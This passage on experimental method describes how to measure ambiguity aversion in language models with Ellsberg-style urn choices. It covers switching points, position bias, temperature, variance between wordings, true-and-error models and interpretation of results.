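The urn experiments on language models have tested only the equivalent of the last row. A 96% share there does not imply a very strong aversion, because this model would give up only eight percentage points of winning chance to avoid the unknown urn. A model with k = 8 and m = 0.10 would give up 40 points, yet it would also take the known urn 96% of the time at 50 balls. The two models differ clearly at 45 balls, where the second takes the known urn 94% of the time.

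Each colour gets its own matching probability. Under subjective expected utility (SEU), the matching probability for red is the chooser's probability of red, so the figures for red and black must add up to 1. Figures of 0.42 for red and 0.58 for black are consistent with SEU and a belief that there are fewer red balls. If a model's figures are 0.42 for both colours, they add up to 0.84, which no single set of probabilities can produce, and the missing 0.16 measures the model's ambiguity aversion. For maxmin choosers, *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) states that, under certain technical conditions, matching probabilities depend only on the events' underlying probabilities if and only if there is no ambiguity.

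Position bias can look like a low matching probability. If the first option gets a bonus of b score points and the known urn always comes first, the switching point falls by b/k. A bonus of 0.8 makes a neutral model switch at 42 balls instead of 50 when k = 10, but at 48 when k = 40. Fitting m separately for each layout shows the bias, and averaging over the layouts removes it if the bonus is constant.

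The known urn could hold 20, 30, 40, 45, 49, 50, 51 or 60 winning balls. Including 49, 50 and 51 helps the researcher detect tie-breaking. The researcher fits the curve without the answers at 50, then checks whether those answers lie on it. A model that breaks ties towards known odds will take the known urn far more often at 50 than the neighbouring values predict. Tak and colleagues used chances from 30% to 70% in their risk tests but left out 50% to limit fixation on that number, whereas their urn test used only 50%.

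After a pilot, most of the questions should go near the switching point. In the example, one answer at 42 balls carries nearly seven times as much information about m as one at 50, where the model almost always gives the same answer. Buchanan and Foster recommend this two-stage approach for estimating risk aversion, but they did not use it because they wanted to give every model the same menus.

### Caution or a wide range of possibilities?

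A matching probability of 0.42 does not explain why the model avoids the unknown urn. A maxmin chooser who thinks the urn holds 42 to 58 winning balls would have that matching probability, and so would a chooser who thinks it holds 30 to 70 and gives the worst case 70% of the weight. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, ambiguity aversion cannot be separated into the ambiguity someone perceives and their attitude towards it.

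Stating the range in the prompt helps to separate them. If the urn holds between 50 − h and 50 + h winning balls and the chooser gives the worst case a weight of w, the switching point in balls is

50 − (2w − 1)·h.

With w = 0.7, the chooser switches at 46 balls for a range of 40 to 60, at 42 for 30 to 70, and at 30 for 0 to 100. How fast the switching point falls as the range widens determines w, as long as the model uses the stated range. A fixed reluctance to choose anything called "unknown" would lower the switching point by the same amount for every range.

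### What temperature should and should not change

For one-token answers, temperature divides the whole score gap, k(p − m). Halving the temperature makes the curve twice as steep, but the gap is still zero at p = m. A researcher can therefore fit the curve separately at several temperatures and check that m stays at 0.42. Buchanan and Foster propose the same check for their measure of risk aversion but report no results. Passing the check shows that random sampling did not produce the switching point, but it does not show what did, since a switching point created by position bias would be equally stable.

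In reasoning models, temperature also affects which arguments the model writes, and this can change its matching probability, m. Suppose a model writes one of two arguments. The first considers the worst case and leads it to choose the known urn whenever that urn holds more than 30 winning balls. The second assumes the unknown urn has an even mix and leads it to choose the known urn only above 50. If the worst-case argument appears in 60% of runs at temperature 1, the model usually chooses the known urn from 31 balls upwards, so m is about 30%. If that argument appears in only 40% of runs at temperature 0.5, m rises to about 50%.

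Written reasoning changes models' measured attitudes to risk. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their choices first, estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral but rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B.

Helzner could not tell whether temperature had affected GPT-4o's written assessments or its choices, and suggests varying one stage at a time. In an urn experiment, a researcher could generate reasoning texts at temperature 1, save them, and then sample the final answer after each text at several temperatures. This requires a model that accepts its own earlier reasoning as input.

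A model hosted on a company's servers may still vary in its greedy answers because of rounding. The company may also change the model behind a name. Buchanan and Foster used dated versions of GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Haiku, but their Google model had a name ending in "latest", which could later refer to a different version. An experiment should therefore repeat greedy prompts a few times too, and record the date and exact model version.

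### Why 600 draws are not 600 subjects

Running one prompt 600 times measures the model's answer to that prompt very precisely, but doesn't show how the model would answer a paraphrase. A better use of 600 draws is to take 20 from each of the 30 wordings, five in each layout.

Let B be the variance between wordings, meaning how much their underlying known-urn shares differ. Let W be the average variance of single answers within a wording. If layout makes no difference, the variance of the overall average is

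B/30 + W/600.

Suppose the average share is 70% and the wordings' shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. B is then 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance of a single yes-or-no answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.17 for W. The table gives the standard error of the average across wordings for different ways of using the 600 draws.

| Wordings | Draws from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
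| 1 | 600 | 20.1 points |
| 30 | 20 | 4.0 points |
| 60 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 600 | 1 | 1.9 points |

Treating all 600 draws of one prompt as independent subjects gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, but the true uncertainty about other wordings is ten times larger. Even when spread across 30 wordings, the 600 draws give only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Tak and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method that treats every trial as independent, so their intervals are too narrow if trials with the same template tend to agree.

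Drawing once from each of 600 wordings gives the most precise average, but it cannot separate B, the variance between wordings, from W, the variance within a wording. If a model picks the known urn 70% of the time under every wording, B is 0 and W is 0.21. If another model always picks the known urn under 70% of the wordings and never under the rest, B is 0.21 and W is 0. The first model leans weakly toward the known urn and the second has a firm attitude that depends on the wording, but single draws would look the same for both.

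Repeated draws from each wording make it possible to separate differences between wordings from sampling noise. If all 30 wordings had the same underlying share of 70%, their observed shares, each based on 20 draws, would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points. In the example with B = 0.04, the standard deviation would be about 22 points, which corresponds to a variance of 0.0485. Subtracting the 0.0085 that comes from the random draws leaves B, the variance of 0.04 between wordings.

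In a reasoning model, W also includes differences between the reasoning texts. Sampling several final answers from each saved reasoning text would split W into the part due to the reasoning and the part due to the last token.

The 30 wordings are also only a sample, and a researcher who writes them all in one style learns little about other styles. Helzner similarly warns that his results may not carry over to other gambles, because he used the same 30 at every temperature. Adding more wordings still tests only one model, and a claim about language models in general needs many models, preferably from different developers.

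### Estimating errors from repeated questions

Psychologists developed true-and-error models for people who give different answers when asked the same question twice. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* explains that people sometimes choose against their true preference because their attention lapses, they misread the question or they press the wrong button. The models assume that these errors are independent and that true preferences stay the same over short periods.

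If someone answers the same question twice and errs with probability e each time, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement in 18% of cases therefore implies an error rate of 10%, and disagreement in 42% implies 30%.

For the Ellsberg pattern, the researcher asks about red twice and black twice. Let π₁ to π₄ be the shares of choosers whose true preferences are known–known, known–unknown, unknown–known and unknown–unknown, where the first word is the choice for red and the second the choice for black. If the error rates are e for red and f for black, the probability of seeing the Ellsberg pattern in both rounds is

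π₁(1 − e)²(1 − f)² + π₂(1 − e)²f² + π₃e²(1 − f)² + π₄e²f².

Similar formulas cover the other combinations. Four answers can form 16 combinations, but the model has only five free parameters, so the data can contradict it. The parameters are two error rates and three of the four shares, since the shares must add up to 1.

These models can detect Ellsberg patterns that arise by chance. For example, the SEU chooser with error rates of 5% on red and 30% on black produces the pattern in 28.5% of single rounds, but in both rounds only 8% of the time. Its two answers about black disagree 42% of the time. If 28.5% of choosers instead had a firm Ellsberg preference and nobody made errors, the pattern would appear in both rounds 28.5% of the time.

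One round of questions cannot distinguish a preference from noise. *Decision under ambiguity* analysed its students' choices with McNemar tests, which check whether people switch more often in one direction than in the other. Unequal error rates alone can cause such a difference.

*TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) presents a free program that separates random errors from changes in a person's true policy. The method is still disputed. Birnbaum (2013) argues in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* that choice percentages can mislead when a person's repeated answers are not independent. Defenders of percentages concede that their methods misdiagnose some of his hypothetical examples, but they report that his evidence of dependence in one real dataset did not replicate in the two thirds of the data he had not analysed.

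For language models, each wording of the prompt can be treated as a separate participant. When a model answers immediately, separate runs of the same prompt are independent draws, so the assumption of independent errors holds almost automatically. Reasoning models are harder to fit because each run may follow a different argument. Asking all four questions in one conversation would keep the argument the same, but earlier answers could influence later ones. The researcher can instead have the model reason about the urns once, copy that reasoning into four separate conversations, and ask one question in each.

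A true-and-error model treats the minority answer as a mistake. It would describe a language model that takes the known urn 60% of the time as having a true preference with a 40% error rate, even if the scores reflect only a weak lean. It would also count a strong position bias as a true preference, so the experiment still has to vary the layouts.

### Checks with other bets

The two-ball bet is a useful extra check because an uneven mix in the unknown urn can only improve the chance of winning, so neither suspicion nor pessimism about one colour is a reason to avoid that urn. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) lists four ways to draw two balls with replacement: both from a known urn, both from an unknown one, or one from each in either order. Suppose the player wins if the colours match. With one ball from each urn, the ball from the known urn works like Raiffa's coin, so the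 chance of winning is 50% whatever the unknown urn holds. A model that gives up a larger prize to avoid this mixed draw either has not worked out the odds or is avoiding unknown urns even when their contents make no difference.

As another check, the researcher can measure how much prize money the model will give up to avoid ambiguity. The researcher keeps 50 winning balls in the known urn and lowers its prize until the model switches to the unknown urn, which pays $100. If the model's matching probability is 0.42 and its utility is proportional to money, it should switch at $84, since half of $84 is 42% of $100. A different result could mean that utility is not proportional to money. Varying the odds instead avoids that problem because both urns pay the same prize.

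Inferring this price from choices is safer than asking for it, since models' stated prices often disagree with their choices. The payment rule matters too. Kratochvíl and colleagues asked people for the largest stake they would pay to enter each draw, and collected 4,486 decisions. People who named higher stakes were more likely to take part, but those who did had to pay the full amount they had named. The researchers therefore treat the stakes as a rough guide to what a bet was worth, not as strict prices.

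Eight of the study's tasks could also test models on an unfamiliar problem. Each urn holds 5 to 12 balls, exactly one of them red, and the participant does not know how many there are of each other colour. Suppose the other balls can be any of five colours, which together with red would match the six colours in the study's fully specified urns. A chooser who treats those five colours alike expects 0.8 balls of each in an urn of 5, one in an urn of 6 and 1.2 in an urn of 7. An ambiguity-neutral chooser should therefore stop betting on red once the urn holds more than six balls, while an ambiguity-averse one should continue for longer.

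### Predicting choices the model has not yet made

A fitted curve should predict answers that were not used to fit it. The researcher should hold out whole wordings, stories and values of p, because a position bias would also predict new samples from a prompt used in the fitting. If the researcher holds out all the answers at 45 balls, the example curve with k = 40 and m = 0.42 predicts that the model will choose the known urn 77% of the time at temperature 1. A neutral model with the same k should choose it only 12% of the time, however it breaks exact ties.

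The test should compare predicted shares with actual shares, as well as check which option won. In *Predicted preference conjoint analysis*, a study of people's product choices, one statistical model predicted a 97% share for a Roku streaming device, but the actual share was 46%. In another set of options, it predicted 100% for an option whose actual share was 79%. That prediction would count as a success if the test checked only the winner.

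The researcher can check in advance whether the analysis can separate the explanations by running it on simulated answers from a position-biased chooser, a tie-breaker, a suspicious chooser and an ambiguity-averse one. The analysis should identify each correctly. Helzner tested his method on simulated choices and found that questions that are suitable in theory may not help much in practice. Replacing 25 of 50 choices with gambles that should reveal utilities narrowed the uncertainty about those utilities by only about 0.8%.

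### What each result would mean

The table uses a switching point of 42 balls as an example of a value clearly below 50.

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The share is about 50% in every layout, whatever the odds | Random choice |
| The share depends on the layout and hardly on the odds | Position or label bias |
| The switch comes at 50, with a jump in known-urn choices at exactly 50 | Tie-breaking habit |
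| The switch comes at 42 for red and 58 for black | Belief that red is scarce |
| The switch comes at 42 for both colours, but at 50 when the person filling the urn did not know the bets | Suspicion |
| The switch comes at 42 for both colours with urns, but at 50 in unfamiliar stories | Recall, or a preference limited to urns |
| Some wordings nearly always lead to the known urn and others almost never do, at the same odds | Firm attitudes that depend on the wording |
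| The switching point of a reasoning model moves with temperature | Different arguments at different temperatures |
| The model pays to avoid the unknown urn even in the two-ball bets | Misunderstanding, or a dislike of unknown urns whatever the odds |
| The switch comes at 42 for both colours across layouts, wordings and stories, and at 50 when the prompt announces the mix | Ambiguity aversion |

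Several of these results could occur together. For example, a model might switch at 42 balls on average, favour the first option and also choose differently when the wording changes. The result in the last row is the strongest evidence for a preference when the model also accepts the two-ball bet on the unknown urn, as maxmin allows, and the fitted curve predicts the choices the researcher set aside.

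### Which steps have researchers taken?

Bini and colleagues and Nobandegani and colleagues each tested for the full Ellsberg pattern, and Tak and colleagues randomised the order and the wording. None of the three experiments did both, and none varied the known odds to find a switching point. Wang, Lin and colleagues came closest to measuring a matching probability, but they used phrases such as "likely" instead of an urn.

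In research on known odds, Buchanan and Foster went further by combining mirrored menus, repeated questions and several wordings, but they tested predictions on new menus only for the models they had fine-tuned. None of these studies applied a true-and-error model, offered the two-ball bet or measured a price for avoiding an unknown urn.

The main part of the experiment is practical to run. Eight values of p, two colours, 30 wordings and 20 draws require 9,600 answers per model at each temperature. That is about one and a half times as many as the preregistered experiment on preference reversals collected from each model.
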